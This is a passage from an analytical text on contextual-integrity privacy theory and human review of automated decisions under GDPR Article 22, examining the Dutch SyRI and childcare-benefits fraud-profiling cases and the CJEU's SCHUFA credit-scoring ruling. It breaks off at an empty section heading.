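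The procedure also applies to lending. Nissenbaum mentions a well-known reported correlation between creditworthiness and buying premium birdseed. Suppose a lender buys a pet shop's sales records and uses them to help score the woman who applied for the €8,000 loan. This is a prima facie violation because she gave the information to the shop to buy something, and the shop sold it to a lender without her knowledge.

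As for interests, the lender gains if the records predict repayment, and so do some applicants with little credit history, but people who keep no birds may pay more. Fairness counts against judging her by a habit that has no evident connection with her finances. The purposes of lending and shopping support different answers, since lenders need to find people who can repay, while shops need customers who don't have to wonder what a bank will infer from their purchases. The sale looks hard to justify, mainly because the lender already has her account history, which is much more direct evidence of whether she will repay. Someone who cared more about extending credit to people without such a history could disagree, and Nissenbaum offers no formula for settling the disagreement.

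### Why profiles strain the theory

In the birdseed case, the records move from one company to another, so there is a visible flow to examine. But much profiling takes place inside a single organisation that collected each item for a good reason. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. The best-known case is the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Those customers knew that the shop recorded what they bought, but they had not told it they were pregnant.

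In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum identifies three premises behind industry practice and rejects them as a justification for it: companies are entitled to the lower-order data because people gave it in return for a service, they may trade it like other property, and anything they infer from legitimately held data raises no further privacy question. The third premise matters most for profiles. Suppose a medical insurer takes over a fitness-tracking company and uses customers' weight, step counts and habits to predict heart disease. On the industry's view, the loose terms that covered the step counts also cover the prediction. Nissenbaum replies that information about heart disease has its own norms, including medical confidentiality, and that these still apply when the information is inferred.

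Once people learn what an innocuous item reveals, they may also want to restrict the item itself, as Americans did with the Social Security number after its role in identity fraud became clear. Nissenbaum compares this to fertiliser, whose sale the US government moved to regulate because terrorists had made bombs from it. But neither the strict norm for the derived information nor the loose norm for the original item automatically applies to the other. An analyst has to evaluate the derived information, and what the company does with it, as a separate flow.

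Judging whether a flow of information fits its setting is easier for heart disease than for most of what a profile contains. Heart disease is a familiar medical concept, so there are already norms about who should know of it. Data brokers also invent categories, such as "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the countryside. Nobody had expectations about who should know whether a person was "rural everlasting" before the brokers coined the label.

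The loan applicant's score of 585 has a similar problem. It combines information from banking, the courts and perhaps a telephone company, and belongs to none of those settings. An invented category can acquire norms over time, as medical syndromes have. Credit scores have acquired some, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act governs some commercial inferences by regulating their use, though not their creation. A score for "employability" calculated from a video interview has had much less time to acquire norms.

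Some data has no meaning to the people who produce it. Nissenbaum calls mouse clicks, motion readings and bare coordinates "data primitives", and gives the example of researchers who use a phone's sensors and its owner's reaction times to predict an impulsivity disorder. Norms apply to information that people understand, and nobody has a view on who should receive gyroscope readings. *What's Privacy Good for?* objects more generally that contextual integrity covers only meaningful data, such as age, and cannot detect violations by services that constantly draw inferences. This is right about raw signals, as Nissenbaum largely concedes, but it is too broad, because the norms for heart conditions can also be applied to a predicted heart condition. Theories that rely on consent have the same problem with raw signals, since a person cannot make a real choice about a signal whose significance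 she doesn't understand.

Nissenbaum has no complete solution, but proposes that companies let others inspect the steps by which they turn raw data into derived data. Companies would also bear the burden of showing that the results cause no harm, including to people whom a prediction misclassifies. The lender would then have to justify how the 585 was derived from the loan applicant's records before she had reason to complain.

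In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue against a more radical response, which is to give up on types of information altogether. On this view, if software can infer everything from everything, it seems pointless to protect health data while leaving shopping data free. They call this resignation "privacy nihilism" and argue that it rests on too much trust in developers' claims. They call a common fault "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or are unrelated to it. Employability may be an example. A developer has to choose something measurable to stand for it, perhaps earlier interviewers' ratings, and the model then predicts those ratings. A reviewer who sees only the finished score may take it for a fact about the candidate.

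This argument helps only against bad inferences. When Target correctly inferred that a customer was pregnant, she had a stronger complaint than if it had guessed wrong, because the shop had learned something she had not told it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference undermines any rule based only on the type of data, and recommend also considering the actors and purposes.

The theory does not easily account for purpose, however, because purpose is not one of its five parameters. A bank might collect customers' locations to detect stolen cards and later use them to score borrowers. The use changes, but the sender, the recipient and the data stay the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and according to the 2019 article she is "increasingly persuaded". One of her reasons is that a company can now obtain data by taking over another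 firm, even where a direct transfer between them would have been banned or subject to strict conditions.

FIDIS, a European research network on identity, had already added purpose to the theory when it applied the 2004 version to profiling. Its report *A Vision of Ambient Law* considered sensor-filled surroundings that adapt to people by profiling them in real time. Data protection law commonly requires an organisation to specify its purpose and keep to it. FIDIS proposed that, instead of demanding this in every case, the norms should require the purpose to be appropriate to the setting, given how the resulting profiles would categorise people. A lender that openly declared its interest in birdseed would meet the usual requirement but might still fail this one.

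FIDIS took norms of distribution to require reciprocity. If customers are transparent to companies, they should be able to see the profiles that companies apply to them. The loan applicant could then insist on seeing the categories the lender had placed her in, as well as the data she had supplied. But reciprocity is only one of many transmission principles, and Nissenbaum says in the 2007 essay that it does not govern the flow of information between patients and physicians. Making it a general rule for profiles therefore requires a separate argument, which FIDIS bases on the imbalance of knowledge between citizens and the organisations that profile them.

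### What the norms imply for human review

Nissenbaum and FIDIS discuss flows of information, but neither works out what the norms mean for a reviewer under Article 22. The three consequences below are inferences from the theory, illustrated with the warehouse worker whom the software flagged for lateness.

A reviewer cannot undo the breach that occurs when a profile receives data it should never have contained. Suppose a broker sells the employer records of the worker's pharmacy purchases, and the software lowers her performance rating and flags her because of them. A conscientious reviewer notices this and cancels the flag. The worker keeps her job, which may be what she cares about most, but her employer still knows what she buys at the pharmacy, and the reviewer now knows too. If the software shows only a rating, the reviewer may not even be able to tell that the pharmacy records affected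 it.

She could have the records deleted and stop further purchases of such records, if she has the authority. That would limit the damage, but the original flow would still be inappropriate. The Working Party's guidance tells reviewers to consider all the relevant data, but pharmacy purchases might well predict absence from work, so statistical relevance can't determine whether they belong in the profile. Someone has to decide what may enter the profile before anyone can sensibly ask whether the review is meaningful.

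The opposite problem arises when the profile contains too little. A clocking record shows that the worker arrived at twenty to ten, but not why. If she had spent the night in hospital with her father, individual justice seems to require that the reviewer find out. But asking her creates a new flow of information, in which she tells her employer about her father's health because her job may depend on it. Her father, the subject of the information, has no say. Some workers would rather accept the flag than explain, so a reviewer should not take silence as proof that there was no good reason.

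Changing the parameters can reduce the conflict. The reviewer could ask whether there was a family emergency without asking who was ill, or a personnel officer could look at the evidence and tell the manager only that the absence was excused. Either way, the less the reviewer learns, the harder it is for her to judge how far the circumstances excuse the lateness.

Human review can also be a condition of the information flow itself. The 2019 article cites a US health privacy rule under which a clinic may show patients their psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's prior approval, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires a judge's warrant based on probable cause. In both cases a person's decision is the transmission principle, or part of it. An employer could adopt a similar norm that allows monitoring software to pass a lateness flag to a manager only after a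 reviewer has compared it with the leave calendar.

Such a norm places a reviewer between the profile and those who might act on it. This is earlier than under Article 22, which concerns whether a person took a meaningful part between the profile and the decision. If the worker had been at the dentist, her manager would never see the flag. The norm might also be useful for AI agents that both pass on information and act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the law in the EU, the United States and India has yet to address an agent that acts on an inference without a human decision. In Europe, though, Article 22 seems to cover at least some of these cases, if the effects on the person are serious enough.

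A reviewer who approves every flag within seconds has not met the condition, just as a judge who signed warrants without reading them would defeat the purpose of requiring them. A reviewer's approval also would not make every flow acceptable. The employer, for example, would have no better claim to the pharmacy records if a reviewer signed off on them.

There is some evidence that how acceptable people find a decision depends on whether a human makes it. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, randomly assigned 777 participants in the United States to one of four scenarios: health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Participants rated the acceptability of human and automated decisions, and significantly preferred human ones in three of the four scenarios. They valued human judgment, an understanding of context and attention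 to factors that can't be quantified. Many also treated privacy risks as part of fairness. The preference did not hold in every scenario, which is consistent with a theory in which norms depend on the setting. But participants were judging who or what should decide and the risks of automated systems, so the study is only indirect evidence about the terms on which they would allow information to be shared.

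### Old norms, disputed settings and power

Critics have long complained that a theory which starts from existing norms favours the status quo. Nissenbaum admits in her book that the first step is "inherently conservative", because it flags any departure from entrenched practice. The evaluation that follows is meant to correct this, since it can justify a new practice that is morally better. In the 2019 article she explains that entrenched norms deserve a presumption in their favour because they represent a settled compromise between many interests. She anticipates the objection that norms often become entrenched because they suit the powerful, but can only hope that careful analysis will expose such cases.

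The harder cases are old practices that harm people without breaking any norm. If an industry has always judged applicants by their postcodes, a new model that does so faster may not break any established norm. Part of Nissenbaum's reply is that an analyst can set out the flows and assess them directly against interests, values and purposes, without comparing them to an older practice. This makes the theory less conservative, but its conclusions then depend much more on the evaluation, which critics consider its least definite part.

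In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis develops that criticism. He asks what would happen if a neutral judge applied the theory to disputes between companies and individuals over many years. The judge would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other contested values without a ranking of them. The parties would even dispute what the setting is. Nissenbaum has compared Google's search engine to a public library, where reading habits are confidential. Google would probably say that its users are consumers of a service, while advertisers and website owners would describe the setting in other ways. Each description is partly true.

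The library comparison does not reliably protect users either. Diamantis had to show his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card, so if Google is like a library, perhaps it may demand identification before every search. Loan applicants face the same uncertainty, since an online lender could call itself a bank, a marketplace or a technology service and invoke whichever norms suited it.

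Diamantis expects this vagueness to help whoever can afford better lawyers, and rulings that wrongly permit a practice to accumulate. Suppose a company sells workers' health data to employers. If a judge wrongly forbids the sale, the company can alter the practice slightly and try again. But if the judge wrongly permits it, other companies follow, people come to expect such sales, and that expectation becomes the norm that the next judge consults. Companies can also avoid the courts by changing their practices so gradually that nobody notices a breach.

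Nissenbaum's evaluation could in principle condemn the new norm even after everyone had got used to it, so Diamantis goes too far when he says the theory then offers no recourse. But somebody would have to demand the evaluation, and the outcome would depend on the open-ended values that he distrusts. He is also predicting how courts would act, and there is no record of decisions under such a rule to test his prediction. He says contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

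The prediction is weaker if legislators write the norms and judges only apply them. The 2010 book recommends separate laws for separate sectors, with the specific rights following from one general right to contextual integrity. A statute that named the senders, recipients and types of data allowed in consumer lending would leave a judge much less to decide. But it would not remove the problem of power because, according to Diamantis, industry can influence legislators and regulators more easily than judges.

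Other recent work tries to bring power into the theory itself. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a symposium on contextual integrity where several speakers thought the theory's treatment of power was underdeveloped. The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri proposed adding parameters for vulnerability, such as how far a person depends on a platform. The greater the imbalance of power, the less it should take for someone to count as vulnerable. A loan applicant with one possible lender would then have a stronger claim to count as vulnerable than an applicant with ten, even if all the lenders collected the same data on the same terms.

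Some scholars propose limits that no local norm can override. Diamantis suggests banning some practices outright, and mentions facial recognition in public places. At the symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed a minimum standard of dignity, drawn from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on the capabilities that people need for a decent life. They tested it on a flow of data in US employment that might support workers' bodily health while eroding their "affiliation", roughly their ability to live with others in mutual respect. Under their standard, an employer cannot justify pushing one capability below its minimum by improving another. A reviewer would therefore have to judge how much stigma from a health programme was too much, and could not approve a programme that exceeded that limit on the grounds that it made workers healthier.

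## Two Dutch welfare-fraud profiles: SyRI and the childcare benefits risk model

Two Dutch systems for detecting welfare fraud used software to select cases for staff to examine, but they failed for different reasons. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system for risk indication) combined the records of several public bodies to find people worth investigating, and it failed mainly because of the information it used. The tax authority's risk classification model scored applications for childcare benefits, and its failure was mainly due to the people who reviewed its results.

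### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies were linking records to find fraud well before parliament gave SyRI a statutory basis in 2014. Joint intervention teams used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of their 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, according to *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court judgment that ended the system.

SyRI was open to municipalities, the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions, the tax authority, the immigration service and supervisors such as the labour inspectorate. Two or more of them formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a particular project. Their request had to state the project's aim, the data each member would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use.

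They could choose from 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education funding, fines, permits and legal compliance records. For health insurance, they could use only whether a person was insured. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found it difficult to think of personal data outside the list, and the court agreed.

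A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. Its software then compared the coded records with the risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, with rarer indicators adding more, and the software dropped anyone who scored below a fixed cutoff. The government gave parliament a few examples of indicators. One was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Another was two benefit recipients living together while registered at different addresses.

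The foundation decoded the records of those above the cutoff and sent them to the labour inspectorate. Analysts there looked for errors and judged whether each case deserved investigation. If they thought it did, the minister sent the participating agencies a risk report identifying the person as an increased risk for fraud or other unlawful conduct. The police and prosecutors could also receive the report on request. No agency could impose a penalty based on the report alone, but the report stayed in a register for up to two years. The agencies told the minister what they had found, and the inspectorate could use their findings to adjust the model.

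Nobody had to notify the individuals concerned. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report about them, but they would first have to suspect that it did.

After 2014 the government started five projects, including ones in Rotterdam (in the Afrikaander neighbourhood and in Bloemhof and Hillesluis), Capelle aan den IJssel and the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem. The State confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The claimants objected that searching only such districts will turn up more irregularities there than elsewhere, which then seems to confirm the districts' reputation.

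### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The claimants were a coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the foundation Privacy First, supported by the country's largest trade union federation. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right if the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, is necessary in a democratic society, and is proportionate to the aim.

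The Hague District Court accepted much of the State's case. It agreed that social security depends on public money and on people's willingness to pay for one another, and that fraud damages both. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these sums. The court found a pressing social need for measures against fraud and thought the government should use new technology to fight it. It did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked, although the claimants said its projects had produced nothing. It also rejected their description of SyRI as a random trawl through people's data, because the law listed every category of data that could be used.

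The court found the legislation disproportionate, largely because the State had kept the system secret. The State refused to disclose the risk model and the indicators, even to the court, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the court said it could not check this. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and those who had not been the subject of one could not find out whether the agencies had used their data properly.

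Because of the secrecy, the court also could not tell whether the safeguards prevented discrimination. It thought that SyRI might inadvertently connect fraud with low social status or an immigrant background. Levitina writes that the Netherlands discontinued SyRI because of discriminatory practices based on income and ethnicity. This goes further than the court, which found a risk that nobody outside the system could assess but did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated.

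Another defect was that no independent party checked in advance whether the project needed all the combined data. Each agency decided only whether its own data was necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The inspectorate's analysts checked for errors, but the court held that this was not enough to justify the legislation, because the public could not know how they made the final selection and the people they selected received no explanation. The court made no finding that the analysts were careless or deferred to the software. They may have done excellent work, but the law gave nobody outside the system a way to verify it.

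The claimants also argued under Article 22 of the GDPR that a risk report was itself an automated decision, and that removing false positives did not amount to meaningful human intervention. The State denied this and added that the exceptions would apply in any case. Relying partly on the Working Party's guidance, the court agreed with the claimants that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows. It left open whether the report was a solely automated decision and whether an exception covered it, because it could decide the case under Article 8 alone. The Court of Justice later ruled in SCHUFA on when a score counts as a decision.

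The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It refused to order the State to publish the models from two earlier projects or to destroy all the data SyRI had collected. According to Privacy First, the State did not appeal, and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using the system in 2019.

### Two flows through the contextual integrity procedure

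The court reasoned from data protection principles such as transparency and data minimisation. Nissenbaum's procedure helps separate the objectionable parts of SyRI from the rest. The table applies it to two information flows. The usual terms it lists are ordinary expectations, which another analyst might describe differently.

The first information flow was in Waterproof, a precursor to SyRI that began in 2005. It used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. A very low reading might mean that a claimant lived somewhere else, and a high one that she lived with someone. The second is the flow of a claimant's benefit record into SyRI.

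| Parameter | Water use in Waterproof | Benefit record in SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A water customer on social assistance | A claimant in a selected neighbourhood |
| Sender | The water company | The municipality that pays her benefit |
| Recipient | Usually the company's billing staff; now officials checking benefits | Usually the staff who handle her claim; now the foundation, and the inspectorate if she scores above the cutoff |
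| Type of information | Litres used, which now serve as evidence of who lives at the address | Benefit details, now combined with debts, taxes, property and other records |
| Transmission principle | Usually supply and billing; now a government check that she did not ask for | Usually a condition of receiving the benefit; now compulsory sharing without individual notice |

The flow of water data departs from the usual norm in its recipient and transmission principle, and the consumption figures have taken on a new meaning. The flow is therefore a prima facie violation, but the government has a reasonable case for it. The amount of social assistance can depend on who shares a home, false answers are hard to detect, and reading a meter is less intrusive than sending an inspector to search the home for signs of a second resident. However, a meter records the use of everyone in the household,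 including people who claim nothing, and a leaking pipe or a long hospital stay can make an honest claimant look suspicious. Water companies also exist to supply something everyone needs, and customers should not have to consider how their consumption will look to a welfare office.

A municipality that already had reason to doubt one address could probably justify asking for one reading. Collecting readings in 65 municipalities is much harder to defend, unless less intrusive checks have failed. The data protection authority criticised the linkage at the time, and the government then moved such work to a separate environment it called the "black box".

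The State's argument is strongest for the benefit record, because fraud detection is part of the setting the information came from and not a commercial use added later. A claimant expects the municipality to check what she has told it, so its own fraud staff breach no norm by reading her file. Detecting fraud also serves the purpose of the welfare system, which is to get money to those entitled to it and not to others.

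But that purpose doesn't justify everything SyRI did with the record. The foundation combined it with information from other settings, such as her tax affairs or student finance, and she had no way of knowing. The court expected that people who don't trust the government to protect their privacy would be less willing to give it information. This matters under the theory too, because a welfare office depends on claimants being frank about their income, health and relationships. Combining their records may catch some fraud but make the office worse at its main job.

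The court described an alternative that would breach the norms less. The State had cited earlier rulings in which the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for most social security disputes, accepted record linkage to select cases for inspection. Those cases involved limited data and objectively justified profiles. A claimant could have anticipated such a check, since it involved fewer senders and fewer types of information than SyRI.

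The risk report needs a separate assessment because it contains information that no agency had before. Even if every record used to produce it came from an appropriate source, the statement that a woman posed an increased fraud risk could reach the police without her knowledge. The analysts' approval was part of the transmission principle, since no report went out until a person had judged the case worth investigating. But unlike a judge who issues a warrant, the analysts worked for an inspectorate that could itself take part in a project, and they applied criteria that outsiders could not examine.

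The State's reason for secrecy deserves some weight, because a fraudster who knew that garages added points to a risk score could rent them in someone else's name. This justifies hiding the exact indicators and the cutoff from the public, but it is a poor reason for hiding them from judges or an independent inspector, or for never telling a person that the agencies had looked into her affairs and found nothing. The court suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for the model's secrecy.

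### The childcare benefits risk model

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to repay some of it. From 2013, the authority's benefits division used the risk classification model to decide which applications and changes its staff should check by hand.

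The main account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) on how the benefits division used applicants' nationality. The AP began its inquiry after a tip in 2017. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the AP that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits division admitted that this had been incorrect or incomplete.

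The division trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. The model compared each application with these examples using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator added points to a total, which the model converted to a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff for review. The division said that in principle staff checked every application above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that.

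One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though the director stressed that this alone could not produce a high score. The model treated all foreign nationalities alike and counted a person with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The AP could document the indicator's use from March 2016, while the tax authority said it dated from 2013. The indicator was dropped in October 2018, after retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

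Nationality affects the conditions under which someone lives lawfully in the Netherlands, so the AP accepted that the division could use it to decide whether an applicant qualified for childcare benefits. But the indicator was a poor measure of eligibility. A German mother who had registered with her municipality met the residence condition just as a Dutch mother did, yet she received a higher risk score. The division could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with registration or a residence permit. The AP therefore found the division's indicator unnecessary, which made it unlawful. It also found the indicator discriminatory.

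Contextual integrity is awkward to apply to this case because only the purpose changed. The information was first used to establish a right to the benefit, and then to estimate the risk of an error.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further and calls the use of the model racial profiling. It argues that using nationality to score fraud risk assumes that some groups are more inclined to commit fraud, and so treats people differently by ethnicity. The AP had considered racial discrimination but did not find enough evidence that the division intended to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that using nationality would do so. Both agree that the indicator put applicants without Dutch nationality at an unjustified disadvantage.

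### What the reviewers knew

An application with a low score was approved automatically. If the model selected an application, an employee examined what the parent had entered or contacted the parent, often to ask for documents. The employee could approve all or part of the claim. According to Amnesty International, staff could also label a parent a fraudster, even for a minor mistake.

The tax authority told the AP that its employees did not know why the system had selected a case. They could see an applicant's nationality in the benefits system, but not whether it had contributed to the score. An employee who knew that an applicant's German nationality had raised the score above the threshold could have disregarded that factor.

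There is a case for not telling reviewers what the model found. They then have to read the whole file, and may judge it more independently than if they went straight to the suspicious item. Another reason is that the employee had to decide whether the parent qualified for the benefit, not whether the score was right, and could often do so from the documents.

However, the reviewers did know that the system had selected the file as risky, which gave them a reason for suspicion that they could not examine. If an employee noticed a missing signature, she might take it for the problem the model had detected, even if the score had come from the family's nationality and the distance to the childcare centre. She would also struggle to conclude that nothing was wrong, because she could not identify and dismiss the reason for the high score. If her finding later became a training example, the model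 would be trained on her mistake.

The AP nevertheless held that this manual assessment took the model outside Article 22. On paper, the childcare staff seem to have met much of the Working Party's test for meaningful involvement, since they could approve a claim and ask for evidence. The test barely covers whether a reviewer must know what produced the score. Parents therefore lost the special rights that come with an automated decision because an employee was involved, even though neither they nor the employee could have explained the selection.

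The AP's conclusion also depends on which step counts as the decision. Selection could delay a payment while the parent waited for the review, and Amnesty International describes suspension as the immediate effect of selection. If selection was itself the decision, the employee reviewed the case only after the decision had been made.

### The scale of the harm and its causes

According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims of the childcare benefits system by June 2021, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Families lost their homes, went bankrupt or broke up. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee described the injustice as unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

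The losses were so large because the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid if a parent had forgotten to sign the contract with the childcare centre, or had paid her own contribution late or incompletely. For the same childcare costs, poorer families owed more because they had been reimbursed at a higher rate. If two families each spent €15,000 and made the same mistake, the one with a low income, reimbursed at 96%, would owe €14,400, while the one with a high income would owe about €5,000.

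A parent with a fraud label who had to return more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, automatically received a second label for intent or gross negligence. Nobody checked whether the second label was accurate, and it disqualified the parent from paying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which encouraged staff to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was correct.

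The model mostly affected who came under scrutiny. If staff had picked parents at random instead, a parent with a missing signature would still have lost the whole benefit. Under milder rules, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have faced a delay and a request for documents, which is unpleasant but seldom ruinous. The division's director told the AP that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. That is a sensible aim, and the model might have served it under proportionate rules.

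People also came under suspicion by routes other than the model. A separate team investigated organised fraud, usually after a tip about a childcare agency. According to the AP, the tax authority said it did not use the model to choose these cases, though it sometimes looked up the scores of the parents involved. Staff investigating organised fraud also searched by nationality themselves. In 2014, after a report of incorrect tax returns involving 120 to 150 people, they retrieved data on all 6,047 people of Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefits. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

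Amnesty International records that the cabinet later admitted the tax authority was more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or dual nationality. The model's nationality indicator counted parents with dual nationality as Dutch, so it cannot explain why they were investigated more often. Other indicators may have affected them indirectly, but at least part of the discrimination came from employees who chose whom to look up. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

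The state secretary for finance confirmed in a letter to parliament that the government accepted the AP's findings (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The trade publication Computable reported that the AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

### Two different failures

SyRI's analysts received the decoded records of each person above the cutoff, so they seem to have had plenty of information. The problem arose earlier, when agencies pooled records from unrelated parts of people's lives under a law that let them keep the method secret. Better analysts would not have fixed this, because they would still have been reading files that the agencies perhaps should never have assembled.

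The tax authority needed most of the facts in the childcare cases to pay the benefit. The main exceptions were the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it had kept unnecessarily, and its use of nationality to estimate risk. Better review could have helped a great deal here, because employees who saw the indicators behind each score could have recognised weak reasons for suspicion and reported that nationality was leading the model to flag families whose applications were correct. They would still have had to apply the recovery rules, so they might have spared a parent with a correct application but done little for one who had forgotten a signature.

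The evidence of harm also differs. The SyRI case concerned the legislation as a whole, so the judges did not need to find that the system had wrongly accused anyone. In the childcare affair, the harmed families are known, but the model's role in each case is much harder to establish.

### Dutch law after the two cases

In the SyRI judgment, the Hague District Court left in place Section 64 of the act on work and income agencies, a general provision that allows public bodies to form an alliance against fraud and obliges them to give each other the necessary information. It also held that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. Agencies need a law with stronger safeguards to combine records on the scale of SyRI, but the court did not specify how much they must disclose or who should carry out the independent review.

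Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR makes an exception to Article 22 for automated decisions by public authorities. The AP explains that an authority may decide without human involvement if this is necessary for a legal obligation or a public task and the decision is not based on profiling. The tax authority can therefore grant or refuse childcare benefits automatically by applying the statutory conditions to a parent's own circumstances, and the parent can object and go to court. The exception would not allow it to refuse a parent on the grounds that she resembled people who had made mistakes. But if software only selects her file and an employee then decides, Article 22 does not apply by the AP's reasoning, and the authority has to meet only the general requirements that its processing be necessary, fair and free of discrimination.

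The EU's AI Act adds duties for some systems. In its February 2025 position paper *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) warned that the act does not cover every algorithm and that its requirements vary by risk category. Of 700 algorithms in the government's public register, agencies had listed only 25 as high-risk AI systems. The AP linked this low number to uncertainty about what counts as an AI system. That uncertainty could also affect a points-based decision tree like the one the State described in the SyRI case. The AP called for compulsory audits of risky algorithms, including those outside the act's definition of AI systems.

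Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024), about a discriminatory algorithm at the Dutch student finance agency, still described risk profiling as unregulated. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

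## SCHUFA: who decides when a score is handed to a person

In the childcare benefits case, the AP treated the employee's assessment as the decision, so Article 22 did not apply to the model that had selected the file. A company that only supplies scores can similarly argue that its customers make the decisions. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument, and the Court of Justice rejected it in December 2023.

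### The refused loan

SCHUFA gives lenders and other businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its scores estimate, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. In Case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the scoring itself.

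The Court of Justice describes the lender only as a third party, and nothing in the judgment shows whether a bank employee read OQ's application. The Wiesbaden court found that banks in general refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is too low.

### Why the score counted as a decision

The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The Court took the article's three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly, because under the GDPR's preamble a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that the word could cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's automated scoring was profiling. As for the effects, lenders nearly always refused a loan to an applicant with a low score, so the score affected her significantly even though SCHUFA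 itself refused nobody.

The Court therefore held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It treated the calculation as a separate step in which no human took part, and looked at the lender's conduct only to see how much the calculation mattered.

On this reasoning, a loan officer at the bank doesn't necessarily change the result. If she follows the score almost every time, it determines who gets credit, whether she or a computer sends the refusal. The Dutch justice ministry reads the ruling this way in *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to parliament explaining that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the final decision. The Court did not say so explicitly, but its test is hard to read any other way.

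The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which knows how it calculated the score, would have no special duty to explain it. The lender might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information. The woman who applied for the €8,000 loan could then ask both companies why she scored 585 and never learn about the telephone bill that belonged to someone else.

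The Court also called Article 22(1) a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It thereby rejected Thouvenin and colleagues' reading of the article as a right that people have to invoke. An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores therefore breaks the law unless an exception covers the scoring.

The Wiesbaden court saw only one German law that might authorise the scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. Under that section, the data behind a score must be demonstrably relevant by a scientifically recognised method and may not consist only of addresses. But the section regulates the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise their production. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it could.

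If an exception applies, the safeguards must include human intervention by the organisation responsible for the decision, here the credit agency. The applicant might need help from both an employee of the agency and the bank's loan officer. The employee could delete the telephone bill and recalculate the score, but could not make the bank lend. The loan officer could approve the loan despite the score, but would usually not know what had lowered it.

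### What explanation the scoring company owes

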